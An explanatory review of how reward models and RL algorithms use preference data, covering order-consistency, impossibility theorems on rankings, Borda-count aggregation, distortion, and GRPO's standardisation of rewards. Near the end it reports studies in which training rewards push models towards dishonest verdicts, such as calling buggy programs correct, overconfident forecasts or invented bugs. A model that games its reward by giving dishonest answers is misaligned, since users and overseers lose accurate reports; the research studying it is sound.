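Annotators take longer to judge how much better one answer is than to judge which is better, and for some purposes the extra effort is wasted. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a chatbot writes many answers to one question, say 500, and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores affects the choice.

### Learning the order alone

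Sun and colleagues make this the goal of reward modelling. A learned reward $\hat r$ is order-consistent with the true reward $r$ if, for any two responses,

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0$$

The product is positive when both rewards put the same response ahead, whatever the sizes of the gaps.

Nobody can observe the true reward, so training has to aim for agreement with annotators. Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and do so more reliably as the gap in true reward grows. This relationship can follow a logistic, normal or any other rising curve. They prove that a model matching nearly all the annotators' choices orders most pairs correctly, provided the annotators are very accurate. For example, a model is guaranteed to order 70 per cent of pairs correctly if it matches 99.75 per cent of the annotators' choices and the annotators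 are right at least 97 per cent of the time on 95 per cent of pairs.

If a developer only needs to rank responses, a simpler method than Bradley-Terry training is enough. The developer splits each comparison into two examples, the response that won and the response that lost, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won. The log odds of that prediction serve as the reward. This score estimates how often a response beats a typical opponent, while a Bradley-Terry model predicts how likely it is to beat a particular one.

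Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in over 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets, and labels of varying quantity and quality. They simulated annotators with existing reward models, producing labels with error rates between 5 and 38 per cent. They then used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

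These results support the claim that picking good responses doesn't require accurate gaps between scores. They can't show whether accurate gaps help with anything else, because best-of-N sampling never uses them. Sun and colleagues still relied on more than order to report the results, since they measured success by how much the chosen responses raised the simulated judge's score. That measure treats the sizes of the judge's gaps as meaningful.

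### Two prompts and two models

A ranking is not enough when improving a model's responses to one prompt makes its responses to another worse. Such trade-offs arise because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and because the KL penalty limits how far training can move the model. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but by the end the loss had risen on 27 per cent of the comparisons. Some of these may have had wrong labels, in which case a higher loss is an improvement, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common real trade-offs are.

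Their impossibility theorem needs just two prompts and two models. The first model gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree about this, but they disagree about how much each improvement matters:

| | First model's lead on the medical answer | Second model's lead on the poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 5 | 1 | First |
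| Second developer | 1 | 5 | Second |

Both developers rank the responses to each prompt in the same way, so they produce identical datasets, however many comparisons they make. An algorithm given only the dataset must return the same model to both. Returning one developer's favourite fails the other developer, and returning a mixture of the two models fails both, because each developer likes the mixture less than their own favourite. So no algorithm can always find the preferred model from rankings of responses to the same prompt.

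The theorem doesn't establish how often an algorithm will go wrong, or by how much. A developer who already knows that medical answers matter more can give them extra weight, but that knowledge has to come from outside the comparisons. The proof also assumes that labels depend only on which response is better. If annotators' choices are noisy, how often they choose each response might reveal something about the stakes.

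Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers need cardinal feedback, but their theorem only rules out relying on rankings within prompts. It doesn't rule out rankings of whole models or of improvements, which would also tell the two developers apart. Either developer could answer "Which model do you prefer overall?" or "Would you rather have the better medical answer or the better poem?" without giving a number.

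### One unit and many zeros

A second theorem by Whitfill and Slocum identifies exactly what the within-prompt rankings leave out. Suppose a developer's preferences between models satisfy the four lottery axioms, so some reward $r$ represents them. Another reward $r'$ represents the same preferences if and only if

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x)$$

where $a$ is a positive constant and $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Each prompt can therefore have its own zero, but all prompts must share one unit. The first developer's scores show the difference:

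| Change to the scores | First model's total | Second model's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Add 100 to both poems | 105 | 101 |
| Double every score | 10 | 2 |
| Multiply only the poems' scores by 10 | 5 | 10 |

Only the last change reverses the preference, because it changes the unit for one prompt and not the other.

The proof starts by mixing two models half and half, which gives a total halfway between theirs under either reward. The function that converts one reward's totals into the other's must therefore send midpoints to midpoints, and an increasing function that does this is a straight line. After rescaling, the two totals can differ only by a constant. If the difference between the two rewards' scores were not the same for two responses to a prompt, moving probability from one response to the other would change that constant. The difference must therefore be the same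 for every response to a given prompt.

In this theorem, $r$ also includes how often users send each prompt. If users ask a medical question ten times as often as they request a poem, a developer who cares equally about improvements to single answers needs to make the medical gap ten times as large. If the training prompts already reflect how often users send them, the developer shouldn't count that frequency again in $r$.

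Sun and colleagues found that having annotators compare responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. They attribute this to the larger differences in quality between responses to randomly chosen prompts, which make mistakes less likely. But whether a poem is better than an answer about taxes depends on where the zero is set on each prompt's reward scale, and those zeros don't affect the choice between models. That choice depends on whether improving the poem matters more than improving the tax answer, which developers can learn from annotators only by asking them to compare the two improvements.

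### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how much a developer could lose by relying on rankings. They assume that a language model learns a fixed set of strategies before post-training, such as answering directly or going back to check each step. Post-training changes only which strategies the model uses for which prompts. The model sorts prompts into internal categories and uses one strategy, or a random mix of strategies, for each category. There are far more prompts than categories, so prompts that need different strategies often share a category.

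Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election. The prompts are the voters, the strategies are the candidates, and each category is an electoral district. Each prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by the quality of their responses to it. Training chooses a winner in each district and can also redraw the districts, within the limits of what the network can represent.

In their simplest example, three prompts share one category and the model has to choose one of three strategies. These numbers satisfy the example's conditions:

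| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. Strategy A gets the most points, although C has the highest total utility. C is never the best strategy but is always close to it.

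No voting rule that uses only the ballots can solve this problem. If C were worth 0.1 on each prompt instead of 0.9, all three ballots would stay the same, but C's total would be only 0.3 and A would be the right choice. With identical ballots, the rule can't choose C in one case and A in the other.

### Why the loss grows with the number of strategies

Zhao and colleagues prove that every algorithm that learns from rankings alone has the same problem, even with unlimited, error-free data. For any such algorithm, there are utilities for which the best possible average is larger than the algorithm's by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of strategies.

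A simplified version of their construction shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies, and the model can't tell the prompts apart. The prompts fall into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 is best for every prompt in group 1, strategy 2 for every prompt in group 2, and so on up to strategy 10. Whatever mix the algorithm chooses, it uses at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10 per cent of the time. Say this is strategy 7.

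Now suppose that on group 7's prompts, strategy 7 has a utility of 1 and the others have almost none, while on all other prompts every strategy has a utility of about 0.01. Tiny differences in utility keep all the rankings unchanged. Always using strategy 7 would give an average utility of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$. The algorithm gets at most $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$, less than a fifth as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the best average utility is about 50 times the algorithm's.

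Noise in annotators' choices is sometimes enough to prevent this loss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that RLHF succeeds when the log odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference in their utilities. But they prove that the loss still occurs if the chance of choosing a response equals its share of the pair's total utility.

| Utilities of the two responses | Choice rate if log odds equal the difference in utility | Choice rate if it equals the share of utility |
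|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.009 and 0.001 | 50.2% | 90% |

Both columns follow Bradley and Terry's formula. In the first, utility is the logarithm of an item's strength, and in the second it is the strength itself. If utility is the logarithm, choice rates don't determine each prompt's zero, but they give all prompts the same unit, which the choice between models requires. If utility is the strength, choice rates don't determine each prompt's unit, so a trivial choice can look the same as an important one. Choice rates within prompts fit both versions equally well, so they can't show which is right. Standard logistic noise therefore solves the problem only if the developer correctly assumes that log odds measure utility.

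In the second version, the worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to $m$, not $\sqrt m$, because Zhao and colleagues let some prompts matter far less overall than others. By contrast, the noiseless theorem has the utilities of the strategies add up to 1 on every prompt.

### How far this applies to real training

These are worst cases, with utilities constructed to make the algorithm's choice look bad. Real utilities need not be so unfavorable. In Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, counting wins usually led to the same choice as adding up payments.

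The assumption of fixed strategies is more debatable. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that training on a single example can improve reasoning, and that models already show some reasoning behaviour before reinforcement learning, but they say researchers are actively debating how such training works. If training can create a new strategy that is best on every prompt in the three-prompt example, no trade-off remains.

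The argument applies best to prompts that look alike. A language model can easily tell a request for a poem from a question about medicine, so it doesn't have to use the same strategy for both. A better example is a pair of mathematics problems, only one of which contains a trap that the model can't see in advance. Checking every step wastes time on the problem without the trap but prevents a mistake on the other, so it is a compromise candidate.

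Zhao and colleagues tested whether annotators would penalise this sort of checking. They took pairs of correct answers, one of which went back over its own reasoning, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. With standard instructions, it chose the direct answer 78 per cent of the time on one set of mathematics problems. On a set of mixed problems, it chose the direct answer 52 per cent of the time and the self-checking one 41 per cent. When they compared only the shortest answers of each kind, it still preferred the direct answer, at 72 per cent on the mathematics problems and 56 per cent on the mixed ones, so length doesn't fully explain the preference.

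The experiment shows that when both answers are right, the one that includes checking often loses the comparison. Zhao and colleagues removed all the wrong answers first, so the experiment leaves out the cases where checking would win. They also didn't train a model on these preferences, so they didn't measure how much reasoning ability it would lose.

A few numbers could make up for much of what the rankings leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which asking each voter some numerical questions keeps the best possible total within a fixed multiple of the total achieved, however many candidates there are. The number of questions per voter grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. They also suggest telling annotators to call two responses equal unless one is significantly better, which would stop many small wins from outweighing a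 large loss. This instruction works only for tasks where coarse distinctions are enough.

### Adding up different people's preferences

So far, the utilities on different prompts have all belonged to one person. Whitfill and Slocum limit their theory to this case by treating the preferences as the developer's own. If several people's preferences count, the developer also needs a common unit for comparing utilities across people.

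The British economist Lionel Robbins doubted in the 1930s that science could supply a way to compare different people's satisfaction. In a 1938 article he retold the story of a Brahmin who rejected counting everyone's happiness equally because he claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim, but he could think of no observation that would refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, though he thought the justification was ethical, not scientific.

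Under the theorem about shared units, an annotator's choices can fix the unit she uses across prompts, but not how that unit compares with another person's. Multiplying all her rewards by 10 leaves every one of her preferences unchanged, so her choices cannot rule out that rescaling.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Developers who pool plain comparisons still combine people's preferences, even if they haven't thought about how. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by a form of the Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score. The result holds however the annotators differ, including in their tastes, moods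 and the instructions they follow.

The reason lies in how training minimises the loss. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores finite, the best-fitting scores $u$ satisfy, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(u(a)-u(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a,b)$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. The left side is the total of the predicted win rates for $a$, which rises with its score. The right side is the total of its observed win rates. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore get a higher score. The classifier of Sun and colleagues estimates this average directly.

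Under this rule, the order of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose three annotators prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score. The developer then adds a third response, C. The first three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Now A still beats each of its rivals 60 per cent of the time, but B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, for an average of 70 per cent. B overtakes A, although no annotator has changed their mind about either. (Xing's example, where attention varied between pairs, produced a reversal in the same way.)

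Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who favour A falsely claim that C is better than B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins again. The reward scores would then partly reflect the annotators' tactics, so they would not measure quality alone.

The rule can give a bad result when a minority has more at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 from leaving it out and 20 per cent gain 10 from including it. Including it gives a higher average gain, 2 compared with 0.8, but leaving it out wins 80 per cent of the comparisons.

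If users could report their utilities as numbers, fitting a reward model to them by least squares would recover the average utility and include the grant. This works only if a gain of 10 for one student means ten times as much as a gain of 1 for another, and Robbins doubted that anyone could test such a comparison.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) set Robbins's doubt aside and ask whether pooled comparisons would serve people well if utilities could be compared between people. They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that each person prefers $a$ to $b$ with the logistic probability $\sigma\big(c\,(u(a)-u(b))\big)$. The constant $c$, which is the same for everyone, describes how consistently people choose the response they like better. A training method's distortion is the worst-case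 ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with no loss has a distortion of 1.

An example with four people shows a loss. One of them values response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other three value A at 0 and B at 0.2. A has the higher average, 0.25 against 0.15. If $c = 5$, the first person chooses A 99 per cent of the time, and each of the others chooses B 73 per cent of the time. B then wins 55 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and a method that picks B as a result achieves only 60 per cent of the best average.

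This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. The first person's preference is five times as strong as anyone else's, but it moves their choice rate only about twice as far from 50 per cent. If the curve were a straight line, pooled choice rates would reflect average utility exactly.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can avoid a distortion of at least

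$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

| $c$ | Choice rate at the largest possible gap | Unavoidable distortion | Share of the best average that a method can guarantee, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 20% |

People who choose less consistently cause less distortion when data is unlimited, because their choices stay on the nearly straight part of the curve. But with a realistic amount of data, their inconsistency also makes the choice rates harder to estimate.

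Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about $c$ when $c$ is large, and it grows no faster than $c^2$. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $c$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no permitted rival beats on average, keeps distortion to about $c/2$ in both settings. It uses only pairwise win rates, so some of RLHF's loss comes from how it uses ordinal data and not from the data alone.

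These are also worst cases, and the analysis covers one prompt at a time. It assumes that everyone's utilities use the same scale and that everyone chooses with the same consistency, which makes the developer's task much easier. The four-person example shows that pooling can lose information about strength of preference even under these assumptions.

### What annotators' identities add

A developer can recover some of this information by recording which comparisons come from the same person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person. They prove that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous data can reliably estimate this variation, however much data there is. Nearly all the usual training methods minimise such a loss.

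Suppose half the annotators are indifferent between two responses, and the other half prefer the first with log odds of 4. The average reward gap is 2, but annotators choose the first response 74 per cent of the time overall, so Bradley-Terry training fits a gap of 1.05. They would also choose it 74 per cent of the time if every annotator had a gap of 1.05.

Asking each person twice would separate these cases, just as it separates divided annotators from undecided ones. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person are enough to estimate the variation and make a first correction to DPO, even if the developer knows nothing else about the annotators.

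This correction still measures the strength of each person's preferences relative to how inconsistently that person chooses. An annotator with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can produce the same choice rates as a careful annotator with weak preferences, and recording who made each choice doesn't distinguish them. To add their preferences together, the developer has to decide how much weight to give a unit on each person's scale.

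### Giving everyone the same spread

Whitfill and Slocum make this decision when they divide each annotator's prices by that annotator's standard deviation, which assumes that a typical improvement matters equally to everyone. Other rules are just as easy to defend. A developer could leave the numbers alone, or rescale them so that everyone's best response scores 1 and their worst scores 0, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose two people score four responses:

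| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the developer adds up the original scores, B beats A by 2 to 1. If the developer first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, A and B tie. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation instead (0.43 for the first person and 1 for the second) puts A ahead, by 2.3 to 2. This favours the first person because they like only one response, so their scores have a smaller standard deviation relative to their range.

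Having all annotators judge the same responses removes differences caused by the examples they saw, but it doesn't show whether an annotator whose scores vary little cares less or just uses smaller numbers.

If annotators spread their scores differently, how serious the problem is depends on why the developer hired them. If their job is to apply the developer's own standards, the differences are calibration errors, which the developer can correct by scoring some responses personally and adjusting each annotator's scale to match. If their job is to represent the people who will use the chatbot, there is no correct scale to match, and giving everyone the same spread is a decision about how much say each person should have.

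## What training algorithms do with the size of a reward

A developer who pays annotators to provide prices or detailed grades can still lose most of that information in training, because every training algorithm ignores some changes to the rewards. One of the most popular algorithms ignores how much one prompt matters compared with another, which is what Whitfill and Slocum collected prices to measure.

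### Changes that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning theory divides a task into steps. At each step, a system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate $\gamma$, such as 0.9. If a chatbot gets one score for a whole response, its task has a single step.

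Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to the rewards make no difference to the best policy. Multiplying every reward by 10 is one of them, because it multiplies every policy's total by 10. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

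$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a robot has to walk through three rooms and earns 10 for leaving the last one. Now give the rooms potentials of 0, 3 and 6, give the outside a potential of 0, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. Ignoring discounting, the robot earns 3 for each of the first two moves and 4 for leaving, which still adds up to 10. It can't gain by walking back and forth, because each step back loses the 3 it earned by going forward. The move into the second room used to earn nothing and now earns 3, yet the best policy is the same, so the reward for a single step is a poor guide to how much that step matters.

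Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. With a discount rate of 0.9, adding 2 to every step of an endless task raises every policy's total by 20. But adding a constant can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. If the robot loses 1 for each step inside the building and earns 10 for leaving, it should leave quickly. If the developer adds 3 to each step's reward, the robot earns 2 per step inside and does better by staying. The same could happen with an AI agent that decides when a job is finished.

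When a chatbot writes one response and chance plays no part, the best policy depends only on which response scores highest, not on how the others rank. If three possible responses score 1, 2 and 4, the third is best, and it is still best if they score 2, 1 and 400. The sizes of the scores matter when outcomes are uncertain or when improving one response makes another worse.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

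Skalse and colleagues also prove how much unlimited comparisons would reveal about the rewards. They consider people who compare complete episodes, or shorter stretches of behaviour, by total reward, either without mistakes or with mistakes at the logistic rates that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

| What people compare | Mistakes | What the comparisons leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of any length | Logistic | Nothing about steps that can happen |
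| Complete episodes | Logistic | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike |
| Stretches of any length | None | In some environments only the unit, in others everything except the order and the zero |
| Complete episodes | None | At least the unit and the same kind of shaping |
| Lotteries over complete episodes | None | The unit and the same kind of shaping |

(Except in the first and third rows, the rewards for steps that no policy can reach also stay undetermined.)

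People's mistakes make it possible to estimate the size of a reward. If people choose a step over doing nothing 73 per cent of the time, the logistic formula gives the step a reward of 1. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only that the reward is positive. Skalse and colleagues warn that this estimate relies heavily on the exact form assumed for the mistakes, and the section on choice rates gave reasons to doubt that assumption.

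The third row varies because comparing totals can reveal the relative sizes of individual rewards. If someone prefers three small rewards to one large reward, the large one is worth less than three times as much as a small one. An environment with enough combinations can determine every ratio between rewards, even if nobody assigns them numbers. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources of data determine the rewards well enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but that error-free comparisons don't when outcomes involve chance.

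### Exchanging the unit for β

The KL penalty makes the sizes matter even for a single prompt. The ideal solution weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a response with a lower score still gets some of the probability. If three responses start out equally likely, the solution is:

| Rewards | β | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 4.2%, 11.4%, 84.4% |
| 101, 102, 104 | 1 | 4.2%, 11.4%, 84.4% |
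| 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 0.2%, 1.8%, 98.0% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0.2%, 1.8%, 98.0% |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 3.5%, 25.9%, 70.5% |

Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The last row keeps the order and range of the first but moves the middle score, and no choice of β can make the two rows produce the same result. Measured in log odds, the third response's lead over the second is always twice the second's lead over the first when the rewards are 1, 2 and 4, and always half when they are 1, 3 and 4. The ideal solution therefore treats rewards as an interval scale whose unit has meaning only relative to β.

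Training often stops far short of this ideal. At a β of 0.05, the value in the PPO experiments mentioned earlier, a reward 1 point higher than a rival's multiplies a response's odds over that rival by about 485 million. An ideal learner would then almost always give the top response, however the other rewards were spaced, but real training stops long before that. Developers who train reasoning models with automatic checkers often remove the penalty altogether. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model moves from its starting point, which removes the main reason for the penalty. In both cases, the spacing of the rewards matters mainly through its effect on individual training steps.

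### Standardising within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, has become a standard way of taking those steps. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean reward is uncontroversial. The reasons *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives for also dividing by the standard deviation are that it emphasises differences between responses and keeps the learning signal reliable even when rewards are rare.

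| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 100, 200 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 10 | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 |

The spacing of rewards within a group still affects the advantages. Raising the top reward from 2 to 10 changes all three, and the middle response goes from neutral to discouraged even though its own reward is still 1. *TIAR* (2026) describes this as a coupling problem for developers who want to adjust the reward for one kind of response, such as "I don't know", without affecting the rest.

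GRPO discards the overall scale of a group's rewards. If three poems earn 0, 1 and 2, and three medical answers earn 0, 100 and 200 because mistakes in them are a hundred times as serious, GRPO computes the same advantages for both groups. The advantages therefore lose the shared unit across prompts that is needed to choose between models, however carefully the annotators supplied it. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from a recommendation system in which a reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one list in a group contains a named item, that list gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 or all 40 named the item.

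In smaller groups or with simpler rewards, GRPO keeps even less information about reward size. With two responses, the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order matters, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. When only two rewards are possible, such as one for right answers and one for wrong answers, the advantages depend only on how many responses earned each, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). A single right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the checker awards it 1 point or 1,000.

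### Penalties that lose their size

Developers sometimes choose reward sizes to set how cautious a model should be. Suppose a right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets −4.5 and "I don't know" gets 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is right more than 81.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose the model declines seven times in a group of eight and answers once. After rewards are standardised within the group, that answer gets 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The reward and penalty are now the same size, so training encourages the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a simulated policy trained using GRPO, with rewards that set an 81.8 per cent threshold, ended up with a threshold of 50 per cent. The simulation used a simple table of probabilities,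 not a language model.

The same problem arises in forecasting. The Brier score penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability, so if an event has a 70 per cent chance, a model's forecast of 70 per cent receives a smaller average penalty than its forecast of 90 per cent.

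| Outcome | Chance | Penalty for 70% | Penalty for 90% | Advantage of 70% | Advantage of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.01 | −1 | 1 |
| Doesn't happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1 | −1 |

When an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, the honest forecast of 70 per cent has a lower average penalty than a forecast of 90 per cent, 0.21 against 0.25. Its penalty is slightly higher if the event happens and much lower if it doesn't. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these two differences the same size, so the 90 per cent forecast gets the higher average reward because the event happens more often than not. A larger group made up of these two forecasts has the same problem, because all its members share one outcome. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfidence in GRPO-trained models to this division.

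*AlphaBet* (2026) tested the effect by training a language model to forecast real events with and without the division, using two scoring rules. With the division, the scores for the model's stated probabilities got steadily worse under both rules, mainly because its forecasts became too extreme. Its accuracy in picking the most likely outcome was about the same either way.

### Training without the division

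*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In experiments on mathematics, it produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. But Dr. GRPO also stopped dividing by response length, which is the more likely reason for the shorter answers, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of standardisation alone.

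Later work separates the two changes. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise. When a group's responses are nearly equal in quality, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and dividing by that small spread amplifies the noise. In its experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also found that removing the division helped, improving how faithfully a model expressed its uncertainty by an average of 0.06.

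The strongest evidence for standardising comes from training with several rewards at once. *GDPO* (2026) rewarded a small model for calling software tools correctly and for using the right format. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO, which standardises each reward separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

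Removing the division destroyed the model's formatting, while standardising each reward before combining them worked best. GDPO gives correctness and format the same spread, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their annotators, and this is again a choice of weights. Equal weights happened to suit this task, but a developer who thought format mattered a tenth as much as correctness would have to apply that weight after standardising.

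The results for recommendations were also mixed. Dividing by each group's standard deviation made one model's training diverge when the reward was a share of people's votes, but it helped a smaller model when length was limited. The case for removing the division is clearest when the developer intends the exact sizes of the rewards to matter, as in a scoring rule for probabilities.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how much those sizes can matter once the division is gone. They study rewards for claims that a checker can confirm only on one side. A model that judges computer programs, for example, can prove that a program has a bug by giving an input that makes it fail, but it can't prove that a program is correct. The reward pays $b$ for the unproven verdict "correct" and $r$ for a valid proof of a bug. If the model's proofs succeed with probability $p$, claiming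 that a buggy program is correct pays better on average when $b$ is greater than $pr$. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that training would preserve honest verdicts when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

They tested this in seven settings with small language models. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsed. In one logic task, where $p$ was 0.66 before training, honesty fell below 60 per cent of cases in all three runs at a ratio of 0.92. With $r$ at 1, that ratio corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.72, while a $b$ of 0.6 would put the ratio safely above 1. Lowering $b$ from 0.72 to 0.6 keeps the three rewards (0, $b$ and 1) in the same order, but it would train the model towards honesty instead of away from it.

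The threshold is not exact, because a run that starts slightly below it can still succeed if the model's proofs improve fast enough during training. A larger reward for honesty isn't always better. At a ratio of 3, two models trained on code recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, because rewarding them for finding bugs had trained them to report bugs that weren't there.

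### Clipping, ranks and win rates

Some training algorithms have discarded the sizes of rewards since at least 2013, when DeepMind trained a single algorithm to play several Atari video games whose scores ran on very different scales. DeepMind replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that the same settings could work for all the games. This clipping has a drawback in a game like Pac-Man, where a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200. After clipping, each is worth 1, so the algorithm earns no more reward for eating a ghost than for eating a dot.

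Clipping discards some of the order of rewards as well as their sizes, since the ghost no longer ranks above the dot. A developer can keep the order by replacing each reward with the fraction of the other rewards in its group that it exceeds. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 then become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 10. This suits a reward model whose ranking is reliable but whose gaps between scores are not, because errors that preserve the order don't affect training and no single extreme score can dominate.

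The drawback of using only rankings is that a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, proves that GRPO can accidentally become such a method. In the paper's example, one action always earns 0.9, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.8. To save computing time, the software draws the random result once and reuses it for the whole group. The expected update is then proportional to the risky action's chance of beating the safe one minus its chance of losing to it, or 0.8 − 0.2, so training favours the worse action. With groups of 64, the update towards the risky action is 0.298, compared with −0.025 if the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Gupta did not train a language model, so it is unknown how often this happens in practice.

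### Variance and the speed of learning

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a direction pointing from the wrong answers towards the right ones. If the algorithm doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the variance instead.

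| Right answers out of 8 | Multiplier with the division | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

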